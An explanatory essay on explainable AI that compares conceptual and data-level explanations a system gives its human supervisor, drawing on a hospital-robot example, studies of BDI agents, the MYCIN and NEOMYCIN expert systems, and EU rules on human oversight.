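# Conceptual and data-level explanations from an automated system to its human supervisor

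## Supervisors, and the two levels at which a machine can explain itself

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how computer systems can make their decisions understandable to people. Part of the field deals with systems that work for a while on their own, such as delivery robots, mission planners and software agents, and with their supervisors, who will eventually want to know why a system did what it did. The system can explain a decision in the terms it computed with, such as distances, scores and sensor readings, or in the terms the supervisor already thinks in, such as goals, obstacles and plans. Both explanations may be correct, but they serve different purposes, and much research has gone into producing each kind and converting one into the other.

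The supervisor is whoever sets the system's task, monitors it, can intervene, and answers for the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the job into planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Much of this work consists of making decisions, and an explanation has to help with them. Before a run, the supervisor approves a plan or changes the goal. During the run, the supervisor decides whether to let the system continue. Afterwards, if something went wrong, someone must work out whether the instruction or the machine was at fault and decide whether to give the system the same job again.

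Under the European Union's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. This requirement matters for explanations because a fluent one can strengthen the bias as easily as correct it.

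### One delivery, two accounts

In an invented example, a hospital robot has to deliver samples within 80 seconds. Corridor A is 45 metres long and crowded. The robot's planner predicts a speed of 0.5 metres per second there, so the trip would take 90 seconds. Corridor B is 63 metres long but clear, and at a predicted 0.9 metres per second the trip would take 70 seconds. The robot takes B. The nurse in charge sees it turn away from the shorter route and asks why.

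One possible answer is this:

> Limit 80 s. A: 45 m at 0.5 m/s, predicted 90 s, over limit. B: 63 m at 0.9 m/s, predicted 70 s, within limit. Selected B.

That is a data-level explanation, an account in the system's own working terms. Such terms include sensor readings, coordinates, scores, weights and logged calls to other software. Here is another answer:

> The short corridor was crowded, and the samples would have arrived late. The other corridor is longer but was clear.

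This is a conceptual explanation, which uses concepts the supervisor already works with, such as goals, obstacles, plans and kinds of object. The nurse can act on it immediately by asking visitors to keep the short corridor free or moving the delivery to a quieter hour, without having to consider robot speeds.

A supervisor can see from the numbers, but not from the word "crowded", how narrowly corridor A missed the limit. It would have met the limit at any speed above 0.5625 metres per second (45 divided by 80), about 0.06 more than the robot's estimate. Anyone who suspects that the robot underestimates its speed among pedestrians will want to know that margin.

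Both answers come from the same trace, the stored record of the steps the system took, but the trace alone may not be an adequate explanation. This problem first arose with expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, some of which explained a conclusion by replaying the chain of reasoning behind it. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, note that earlier work called such raw output "naïve explanations", and they consider it better suited to debugging than to other uses. Miller (2017) goes further in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. He argues that a program that extracts and displays a chain of causes has attributed causes but has not necessarily explained anything, since a lay user often cannot interpret the chain however well the program presents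 it.

### Length, scope and the question asked

The two accounts differ in level of abstraction, which people easily confuse with length. Level of abstraction is how far an explanation's vocabulary is removed from the system's working data. Length depends on specificity, which is how many steps or facts the explanation mentions, in whatever vocabulary. The nurse could get a short data-level answer ("A 90 s, B 70 s, limit 80 s") or a long conceptual one, in which the robot collected the samples, found the short corridor crowded, dropped that route because of the deadline and turned into the longer one. If she asks for something simpler and the robot only drops half the numbers, she gets a shorter answer that she still cannot use.

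Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, built this separation into software that describes a mobile robot's routes in English. They treat abstraction and specificity as independent settings and add a third, locality, which selects the part of the route to describe. An office worker may care only about what happened near her own door, while the researchers who built the robot tend to want the whole route in detail. In the hospital, a laboratory technician waiting for the samples might likewise ask only about the last ten metres.

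An explanation also has to fit the kind of question asked. Veloso's (2017) slides on service robots that carry objects and escort visitors around a building list seven questions people might ask such a robot. These include which path it took, what happened by the elevator, how long it took to arrive and what it will do next. Only one of the seven, "Why are you late?", is a why-question. A supervisor who wants to know what happened does not need a justification of the route, whether in conceptual or data-level terms.

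Miller sorts explanatory questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. What-questions are about facts, though answering them may require inferring events that nobody observed. How-questions concern the causes whose removal would have prevented the event, and he includes "what if" questions among them. Why-questions are the hardest, because the answer depends on something that did not happen. Someone who asks why the robot took corridor B usually has an alternative in mind, called the foil. The robot has to guess the foil unless the question states it, as in "Why not A?"

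A wrong guess about the foil produces a useless answer. "A was crowded" answers the nurse's question if she means "why B rather than A?", but not if she means "why B rather than calling a porter?", since a crowded corridor is just as good a reason to call a porter. Miller also reports a classification of foils by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. Adapted to the hospital, their contrasts would be between two properties of one thing (this robot took B and not A), between two things (this robot took B while another took A), and between two times (it took B today and A yesterday). Only the first compares the two corridors on the same run. To explain the last, the planner would also need yesterday's trace.

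The type of question a supervisor asks does not determine the level of the explanation. "Why did you predict 0.5 metres per second in corridor A, and not 0.9?" is a why-question with a clear foil, and it calls for a data-level answer. Some designs nonetheless tie the level to the type of question. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) arranges explanations in layers, with one for "What?" and another for "Why?", and users move between the layers to get finer detail. This is convenient for building an interface, but a nurse who wants a finer answer to the same why-question needs to change the level without changing the question.

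### Whether the account is true of the machine

Suppose the hospital had closed corridor A to robots that morning, and the planner ruled it out for that reason before comparing any times. "The short corridor was crowded" would then be true and convincing, but it would not be why the robot took B. The same holds for the more precise "A: predicted 90 s, over limit". Now suppose instead that the corridor was empty and a faulty sensor reported a crowd. "The short corridor was crowded" would then be false, but it would give the robot's actual reason, which the nurse needs to know to find the fault.

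Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour, whether the explanation is conceptual or data-level. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper's worrying case is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the program's real reasoning. A justification, in Miller's usage, is an argument that a decision was good, and does not necessarily describe how the system reached it. Justifications are fairly harmless as long as nobody mistakes them for descriptions of how the system reached its decision.

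Jacovi and Goldberg argue that supervisors cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to how a system reached its answer by seeing whether the explanation helps them. In their deliberately extreme fictional example, a program explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, although the highlighting shows nothing about how the program reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. They want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, for a particular task or kind of input.

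How hard an explanation is to check depends on the system. If a route planner stores the options it compared and the rule it applied, an engineer can compare its explanation with that record. Engineers can't see as directly how a language model reaches a decision. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely instead on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task and model.

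### The debriefing

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a two-page proposal by Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), sets out what a machine would need in order to satisfy a supervisor on all these points. Their example is an autonomous robot that plans a military mission, carries it out with little or no contact with anyone, and then delivers a summary report and answers a human supervisor's questions at a debriefing. Langley and colleagues think this is far more difficult than explaining single choices as they arise, as a program that recommends products might. A likely reason is that the supervisor may ask about any decision in a long series, including decisions that looked unimportant when the robot made them.

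They call the general capacity explainable agency, and they require four abilities of an agent that has it.

- It can explain the decisions it made while planning. That means stating the alternatives it considered, what it expected of each, and why it preferred the one it chose. In the hospital, corridor A has to appear in the answer although the robot never entered it.
- It can report the actions it carried out, at different levels of abstraction as appropriate, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
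- It can explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted. On request it should also propose what would have been better in hindsight, or describe what it would have done in other situations.
- It can communicate all this in ways that make contact with human concepts, which for Langley and colleagues means beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

The agent must deliver everything else on the list in concepts familiar to the supervisor. The proposal expressly allows the agent to use a different formalism internally, but the agent then needs some way to translate it into the supervisor's concepts. Langley and colleagues add that people often organise such concepts hierarchically, and that this should support "both abstract accounts and drilling down on request". Drilling down means asking for the more detailed account beneath part of an abstract one.

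The explanation given to the nurse sits at the top of a small hierarchy. To deliver the samples on time, the robot chooses a corridor; to choose one, it predicts a time for each; and to predict those times, it estimates a walking-pace speed from its sensor readings. If the nurse doubts that the corridor was crowded, she can ask about that claim alone and get the predicted speed, then the readings behind it, in the same conversation. The deadline and the choice of corridor B stay the same. If the robot printed its whole log instead, it would give her more data without showing her which of it bore on the crowd.

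Langley and colleagues derive three components from the four abilities. First, the agent needs a representation that supports explanation, with terms for the objects, relations and activities of its domain, structures for whole plans, and a notation for the choices it faced and the criteria it applied. They expect this representation to require numbers as well as symbols. The agent also needs an episodic memory that records the states, actions and values it considered, the course of execution, and any anomaly that made it revise the plan. Finally, it needs a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that memory and report it in terms people understand, asking what the questioner meant if necessary.

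The memory is the most important component to include early. Many planners don't need an option after rejecting it. But if the hospital robot deletes corridor A at that point, it can only reconstruct a reason when the nurse asks about A, and that reason may not match what happened.

In a follow-up, *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) rules out such reconstructions. He accepts only genuine insight into why the agent acted, and concludes that agents should make decisions by transparent methods rather than opaque policies learned from large training sets. This requirement secures faithfulness but excludes much of modern machine learning. He also predicts that people will find explanations built around plans more familiar than action-by-action explanations, and he asks that an answer contain only the detail needed to convey the reasons for the decision.

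Neither paper reports a working system. In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of none that met all four requirements, though they thought much of the technology already existed in separate pieces. They suggested evaluating an agent by asking people to rate the clarity and suitability of its answers and by measuring how far they trust it. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, ratings of that kind measure plausibility, so an agent that gives convincing but false explanations could score well. Langley and colleagues also proposed a more objective test of whether people can predict the agent's behaviour in new situations after talking to it. This test is harder to pass with explanations that are merely convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar exercise, in which people try to reproduce a model's decision from the input and the explanation, among the ways researchers have tried to test faithfulness.

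## Why the first answer should be in terms of goals and strategy

Langley and colleagues want agents to be able to give both abstract and detailed accounts, but an agent still has to start with one of them when a supervisor asks for an explanation. There is a good case for starting with goals and strategy, based on what supervisors decide, what they can learn from raw values, how much time they have, and what helps them predict the machine's next move.

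### The argument

Supervisors mostly choose among goals and options. The nurse in the hospital example can extend the deadline, put corridor A off limits, call a porter or cancel the delivery. She cannot change how the robot estimates its speed among pedestrians. An answer that mentions the deadline and the crowd gives her two things she can act on.

Raw values have to be interpreted before they can inform such choices. A predicted speed of 0.5 metres per second ruled out corridor A only because of the corridor's length and the deadline. With a limit of 100 seconds, it would have been fast enough. If the robot reports only the speed, the nurse has to redo reasoning that the robot has already done. Some data, however, need no interpretation. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a neural network that scores the similarity of two pictures. Most people could not follow how it calculates the score,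 but they can look at the pictures and judge the similarity for themselves.

The supervisor also has limited time and memory. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that bans tall buildings and explains its decision by scanning the brain of every member who voted. Residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed the majority. He thinks a complete description of a neural network's calculations would obscure its reasons in the same way. This supports a short answer, but a data-level answer can be short too. Limited time favours a conceptual answer only because the supervisor would have to spend some of that time interpreting the numbers in a data-level one.

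Finally, someone who knows a machine's strategy can often predict what it will do in a new situation, which a list of values rarely makes possible. A strategic explanation is a conceptual explanation of which plan or problem-solving method the system followed and why. Suppose the robot says, "I take the shortest corridor that gets the samples there on time." The nurse can work out that, with no deadline, the robot will drive through the crowd in corridor A. If she doesn't want that, she can forbid it before it happens.

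She could not have foreseen this from the log. "A 90 s, B 70 s, limit 80 s, selected B" fits both a robot that takes the shortest corridor within the limit and one that always takes the fastest corridor. If the limit rises to 100 seconds, the first robot takes A, while the second still takes B. The conceptual explanation "The short corridor was crowded, and the samples would have arrived late" doesn't distinguish between them either. A nurse can understand a single turn without knowing the strategy, but she needs to know it if she will send the robot out again tomorrow.

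### Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy

In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his co-author Lind drew on event reports and on operators' performance in industrial control rooms. They found that operators base their decisions on knowledge of the plant at different levels of abstraction, depending on what control they think the plant needs at that moment. Rasmussen arranged these levels in an abstraction hierarchy, which runs from what a system is for down to what it physically looks like.

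| Level | Power plant | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply electricity safely | Deliver samples on time without hurting anyone |
| Abstract function | Balance of mass and energy through the plant | Budget of time and battery charge |
| General function | Heating, cooling, circulating water | Navigating, driving, avoiding obstacles |
| Physical function | Capacity and pressure of a particular pump | Top speed of the motors, range of the sensor |
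| Physical form | Size, position and condition of the pump | Position of the sensor, dirt on its lens |

Each level of the hierarchy supplies the reasons for the level below it and the means for the level above, so asking why leads up the hierarchy and asking how leads down. For example, asking why a pump runs leads up to its function, which is to circulate water, and asking why the water must circulate leads up again to the goal of carrying heat away and keeping the plant's energy in balance. Asking how the plant circulates water leads back down to the pump, with its particular capacity and location.

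On this view, a supervisor who asks why the robot turned wants an answer from a higher level of the hierarchy, but a printout of sensor readings gives her one from a lower level. However, the levels of the hierarchy don't exactly match the division between conceptual and data-level explanations. For example, "Predicted 90 s, over limit" is a data-level statement about the time budget, which is near the top of the hierarchy. A statement's level in the hierarchy depends on which aspect of the system it describes, whereas its vocabulary determines whether it is conceptual or data-level.

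*Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) proposes that during a disturbance, a computer should combine the plant's measurements into information at several levels of abstraction, so that operators do not have to work out the state of the cooling system from individual gauges. This supports building systems that can explain themselves at more than one level. It gives weaker support for always starting at the highest level, because the operators in the control rooms changed levels as the situation required.

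*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues that the hierarchy has both methodological and conceptual problems, using examples from power plants, the kind of system it should suit best. Designers can still use the hierarchy to anticipate people's questions, but they should not expect every fact about a machine to fit neatly on one level.

### Dennett's three stances

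In *The role of hierarchical knowledge representation in decisionmaking and system management*, Rasmussen (1985) also considers how such a hierarchy serves decision-makers differently in causal and intentional systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of prediction on a related distinction. He describes three stances a person can take towards something whose behaviour they want to predict.

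From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behavior from its make-up and the laws of physics. This works in principle for everything, but it is far too laborious for most machines. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes, as people do when they set an alarm clock, that the parts work as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asks what such an agent would do.

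Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. To predict its next move, it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position than to trace electrons or read millions of lines of code. As Zerilli describes the procedure, one lists the 20 or 30 legal moves, ranks them from most to least rational, and expects the computer to play one of the top four or so. The prediction is imprecise, but it takes very little effort.

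We can describe the hospital robot in the same way. From the intentional stance, it wants to deliver the samples on time and believes that corridor A is crowded. From the design stance, its planner divides distance by estimated speed and compares the result with a limit. Most data-level explanations belong to the design stance.

Zerilli uses this theory to defend conceptual explanations. He argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether an automated decision was justified, provided that it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour at rates well above chance. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone could run a copy of the system and predict every output without knowing why it behaved that way. However, Zerilli is mainly concerned with people affected by decisions, so he treats control over the system as a secondary purpose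 of explanation, while for a supervisor it is a main one.

### Explaining an action by a goal or by a belief

Software built from goals and beliefs, such as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, can produce explanations of this kind directly. The agent's goals form a tree, in which a main goal divides into subgoals and eventually into actions. Conditions on the branches specify what the agent must believe before it adopts a goal. To explain an action, a program can look up the goal above it or the belief that triggered it. Both come from the structure that produced the action, so the explanation can be faithful even if it leaves out most of the tree.

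In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues compared options for what an explanation should mention, using three small studies of characters in training simulations. In the first, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a fire aboard a ship, then explained 12 of the characters' actions in the way they thought most useful to trainees. Of their 88 explanations, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. Harbers and colleagues could classify every element as a goal or a belief. The characters stood in for people, however, so the instructors might not describe a delivery robot in the same terms.

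The second study used 20 people with no experience of firefighting. They read about a house fire and picked the most useful of four explanations for each of 16 actions by the lead firefighter. In the third study, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a simulated cook's actions on a scale of 1 to 5. Each person rated only one kind of explanation, which gave the goal directly above the action, the belief that triggered it, or the next goal or action.

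The kind of explanation people preferred varied with how an action served its goal. The table shows how often the firefighting novices chose each kind and how useful the pancake-makers found it on average.

| Type of action | Novices choosing the goal | Novices choosing the belief | Pancake-makers' rating of the goal | Pancake-makers' rating of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several that are all necessary | 25% | 50% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
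| A step in a fixed sequence | 43% | 34% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| One of several alternatives | 8% | 85% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Necessary only under a condition | 2% | 97% | not tested | not tested |

It makes sense that the novices preferred beliefs when the firefighter had alternatives, because the alternatives serve the same goal and the goal cannot explain the choice between them. Both hospital corridors lead to the laboratory, so "the samples had to get to the laboratory" would not explain why the robot preferred B. The nurse needs to know about the crowd to understand that choice.

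The pancake-makers nevertheless rated explanations that cited goals above those that cited beliefs for every type of action. Harbers and colleagues suggest that people who know a task may care more about the bigger picture, while newcomers need beliefs because those are harder to guess from context. The difference could also come from the method, since the novices chose between explanations and each pancake-maker rated only one kind. No kind scored far above the scale's midpoint of 3. The highest average was 3.4, for explanations that used what came next to explain one of several necessary actions.

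An explanation with only one element was probably too short. When the pancake-makers saw the agent's whole tree and marked what they would mention themselves, they chose 1.7 elements on average, often a belief and a goal. Harbers and colleagues recommend giving both by default. When the agent chooses among alternatives, they would give the goal from one level higher, as in "I cycle to the shop because I want to buy ingredients", since "because I want to go to the shop" would be useless. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, a separate report of the pancake study, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues also conclude that every action seems to need at least one element besides the goal above it.

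A much larger survey supports combining a goal with a belief. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, showed 468 people in the United Kingdom 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation. Seven explanations gave a goal, seven gave a belief, seven gave both, and seven only restated the action. If the robot had prepared a meal, for instance, the belief might be that it was close to a usual mealtime. Participants rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 7. The median total was 42 out of 49 for a goal and a belief together, 38 for a belief, 36 for a goal, and 20 for a restatement. Beliefs scored significantly higher than goals only after the researchers subtracted each person's score for the restatements.

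Including more of the tree does not always improve an explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares full explanations with contrastive ones, which include only what distinguishes the action from an alternative, called the foil. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six elements, but to explain why it did not fetch a colleague's card, the agent needs only two: its own card was available, and it preferred to use it.

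Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. In two of the six scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. He suspects the full explanations were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations also failed in some scenarios. In one, the foil was tossing the pancake instead of using a spatula, so the explanation left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants preferred the full version there, perhaps because they had never considered tossing it.

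All these studies compared conceptual explanations with one another, with a bare restatement or with no explanation. None offered participants the agent's numbers, so the studies are good evidence about what to put in a conceptual explanation but don't show that people prefer conceptual explanations to data-level ones. People may also find an explanation useful without supervising better with it, and only experiments on performance can establish whether it improves their supervision.

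### Objections

A strategic account can hide a fault in the data beneath it. When a dirty sensor reports a crowd that isn't there, the robot's strategy is sound but rests on false data. In Rasmussen's hierarchy, the reasons a system works properly come from its purpose, at the top, and the causes of failure come from its physical parts, at the bottom, so an explanation of the robot's goals won't reveal the dirty sensor. Zerilli accepts that malfunctions may call for a deeper explanation. A reason that people cannot evaluate, such as a statistical link between asthma and recovery from pneumonia, may also call for one. That link probably arises because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, and someone who knew only that the system relied on it could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

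Still, a conceptual answer can expose a fault if it includes the belief the system acted on. The nurse can check "the corridor was crowded" by looking down the corridor, which wouldn't work for a predicted speed. Zerilli gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone given the explanation "there was snow, so it was a wolf" could see that something is wrong with the classifier.

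This works only for faults that contradict something the supervisor can see or already knows. If the corridor really is crowded and the robot underestimates its speed there by 0.07 metres per second, it will reject a corridor that would have met the deadline. Its explanation will sound reasonable, so the nurse will have no reason to ask for more. In close cases like this, the robot should give the margin along with the reason, without being asked.

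Another objection is that a system may have no strategy in the human sense. Zerilli discusses a neural network that classifies offenders by their risk of reoffending, using 80 input variables, three hidden layers and no hand-written rules. In his view, people can still attribute beliefs to it as long as doing so helps them predict its behaviour. He counts its inputs as beliefs about the prisoner and the regularities it learned in training as general beliefs about reoffending. He points to a risk-assessment tool that used 137 variables but whose results researchers could predict from just two, age and number of previous convictions. He admits that the network's only goal, assigning a score, is rather trivial.

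However, an explanation can predict a system's behavior well without being faithful to how the system works. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, both correlated with race, but not race itself. He grants that citing race as the reason for a high score would be somewhat misleading, but thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. This defect is more serious for a supervisor, who might believe the explanation and order the engineers to remove race from the inputs when it was never there. A strategic account of a learned system therefore needs evidence that the system uses the concepts in the account, which researchers have ways to test. Without that evidence, the supervisor should treat the account as an approximation. Zerilli also assumes that such networks have no ulterior motives, which is reasonable for a program that assigns scores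 but harder to assume for one that plans and acts.

Finally, expert supervisors may want the parameters. Hübner and Ricci designed a framework that explains BDI agents at several levels of abstraction because developers, designers and end users need different things from an explanation. A sentence about punctuality wouldn't help someone debug the hospital robot's speed estimates, so in that case the first answer should be data-level.

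The kind of expertise matters, though. The navy instructors knew shipboard firefighting thoroughly, and they usually chose a goal over a belief. For steps in a sequence, 51 per cent of their choices were the goal directly above the action and another 21 per cent the goal above that. An experienced nurse has this kind of expertise, and years on the ward won't make her want sensor readings. Even an engineer may be glad to hear first that the robot rejected corridor A because of the crowd, since that narrows what needs checking to the speed estimate and the readings behind it.

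### European law

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar question about people affected by automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The judgment concerns data protection law and a customer who wants to contest a decision, so it does not settle what a supervisor should receive. Article 14 of the AI Act does concern overseers, but it prescribes no level of explanation and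 does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, originally due on 2 August 2026 for most systems, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

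## How expert systems came to explain their strategy

A program can give a strategic explanation only if it stores its strategy in a form that an explanation routine can read. Many programs don't store it that way. Suppose the hospital robot's programmer listed the corridors from shortest to longest and wrote code that accepts the first one within the time limit. The robot would always take the shortest corridor that met the deadline, but its memory would contain no statement of that policy. Researchers at Stanford University ran into this problem in the late 1970s with MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics.

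Physicians using MYCIN were in much the same position as a supervisor. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN project, points out that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so they must understand the reasons for that advice.

### WHY and HOW

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. Most included a number for the strength of the conclusion, with 1 meaning certainty. The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about identity and tried to establish each rule's conditions. If it couldn't yet settle a condition, it made that condition a new goal and looked up the rules for it, asking the physician where necessary.

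MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who designed the program, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis later turned this command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then explains that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8)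 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The reply ends with the number of the rule it is using.

When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN explains that the category is needed to determine the organism's identity and displays the rule that connects the two. The physician can also type HOW to see how MYCIN established any fact on its list. For the organism's need for oxygen, MYCIN displays the rule that established it. For the staining test, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

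Both commands read from a trace that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node is a goal, with a record of the questions MYCIN asked and the rules it tried, including which condition failed if a rule did not apply. When a rule needs an unknown fact, the goal of finding that fact becomes a new node underneath. WHY moves up the tree from the current question towards the main goal, and HOW moves down a branch. The team built all the rules from about 60 basic functions, which have English templates. The program fills in these templates to put a rule into English, so nobody had to write an explanation for a new rule.

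MYCIN could also use the tree to answer some of a physician's questions about why it had not reached a certain conclusion (the foil). It looked for the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported what had stopped them from applying.

These explanations were faithful because MYCIN displayed the rules it had used in the consultation. They were also largely in medical language, since the program worked with terms such as stains, cultures and organisms. A physician could therefore read MYCIN's trace far more easily than a nurse could read a robot's. The trace's weaknesses became apparent only when someone tried to learn from it.

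### What MYCIN could not explain

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Clancey had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility easily in a tutoring program called GUIDON, and was surprised by how little it could help students. It could not explain why MYCIN pursued its goals in a particular order or why students should believe its rules, and students need to know both because they have to solve the next case themselves.

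The trouble with order shows up in what Clancey calls the steroids rule. It has four conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, the rule suggests three organisms, with *E. coli* the most likely at 0.4. Logically, the conditions could come in any order. But MYCIN checks them from first to last, so it establishes that the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. Whoever wrote the rule was following a strategy of starting with a broad class of disease and narrowing it down. Forty of MYCIN's rules have the same two conditions in the same positions, but the strategy is not written down in any of them. A physician who types WHY gets the list of conditions but no reason for their order.

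In other places the order has no medical reason. MYCIN considers alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroids rule is number 543. Clancey adds in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a later version of the same analysis, that the numbers reflect only when people entered the rules. In one consultation MYCIN asks about surgery, then neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol. Asking about surgery before neurosurgery makes sense, but the rest of that sequence is an accident of numbering. The physician cannot tell from MYCIN's explanations which parts of the order have a medical reason.

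The reasons behind the rules were also missing. One rule prevents MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but nobody had included this reason because MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without it. Someone who may have to override the program does need the reason. A physician treating a child with a life-threatening infection and no other suitable drug might well accept discoloured teeth, but the rule alone doesn't show that this is the choice.

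Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why a rule they followed was correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. He concluded that most rules were habits that had evolved for ordinary cases, where the intermediate steps never change and so aren't worth thinking through.

### Strategic, structural and support knowledge

Clancey sorted the missing material into three kinds of knowledge. The table applies them to the steroids rule.

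| Knowledge | What it is | In the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A plan for ordering goals and hypotheses | Consider factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses |
| Structural | Categories through which a plan can find the relevant medical facts | Steroid treatment makes someone a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences, and such patients tend to have unusual organisms |
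| Support | The justification for a rule | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

Structural knowledge connects the other two kinds of knowledge to the case. A plan to consider unusual causes can apply to any disease, but to use it, the program must be able to look up which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. MYCIN's knowledge base did not state even the simplest facts of this kind, such as that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

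These categories also turned out to be useful for explaining individual rules. One might expect the explanation of a medical rule to go into finer and finer detail, ending in chemistry. Clancey found that people are usually satisfied much earlier, when the explanation reaches an idea they already have. His best example is a rule about the protein level in spinal fluid. It divides the level into five ranges and gives 18 numbers for how strongly each range points towards or away from bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. An expert summarised it at three levels:

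- Below 40, think of a viral infection. Above 100, think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis.
- A low value suggests an acute process, and a high value a severe or long-term one.
- Infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates the production of protein.

Each statement is further from the numbers and easier to remember than the one before. The last could help a student work out the general direction of the rule after forgetting the rest. It would not help with a patient whose level is 70, where the rule weakly favours a virus (0.4) but also allows for bacteria (0.1) and fungi (0.1). The first summary skips that range. A physician with such a patient would need the table itself.

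### NEOMYCIN: tasks and metarules

Davis had already given MYCIN some metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules. According to one metarule, for a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods, another group of bacteria. The principle behind it is to consider common causes first. But the metarule mentions only abscesses and bacteria, so a program's English translation of it would still leave out the principle. Applying the principle to other infections would take a separate metarule for each.

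Clancey and his colleagues therefore rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN, in which the strategy was explicit and separate from the medical knowledge. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes this strategy, which consisted of 30 tasks and 74 metarules. A task is a goal in diagnosis, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding, and its metarules are the methods for achieving it. The tasks and metarules contain no reference to medicine, so in principle the same strategy could direct the diagnosis of a faulty engine.

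The medical facts sit in a separate store, under labels that the metarules can refer to, such as "cause", "subtype" and "strongly associated with". When NEOMYCIN tests the hypothesis that a patient called Mary has an infection, it goes through these steps:

1. The program starts the task "test hypothesis" and records what the task is about, in this case infection.
2. It tries the task's metarules. One applies if some piece of information is strongly associated with the current hypothesis.
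3. The program searches the medical store for a match and finds that fever is strongly associated with infection.
4. The metarule's action is to apply the medical rules that connect the two. They need to know whether Mary has a fever, so the program asks.

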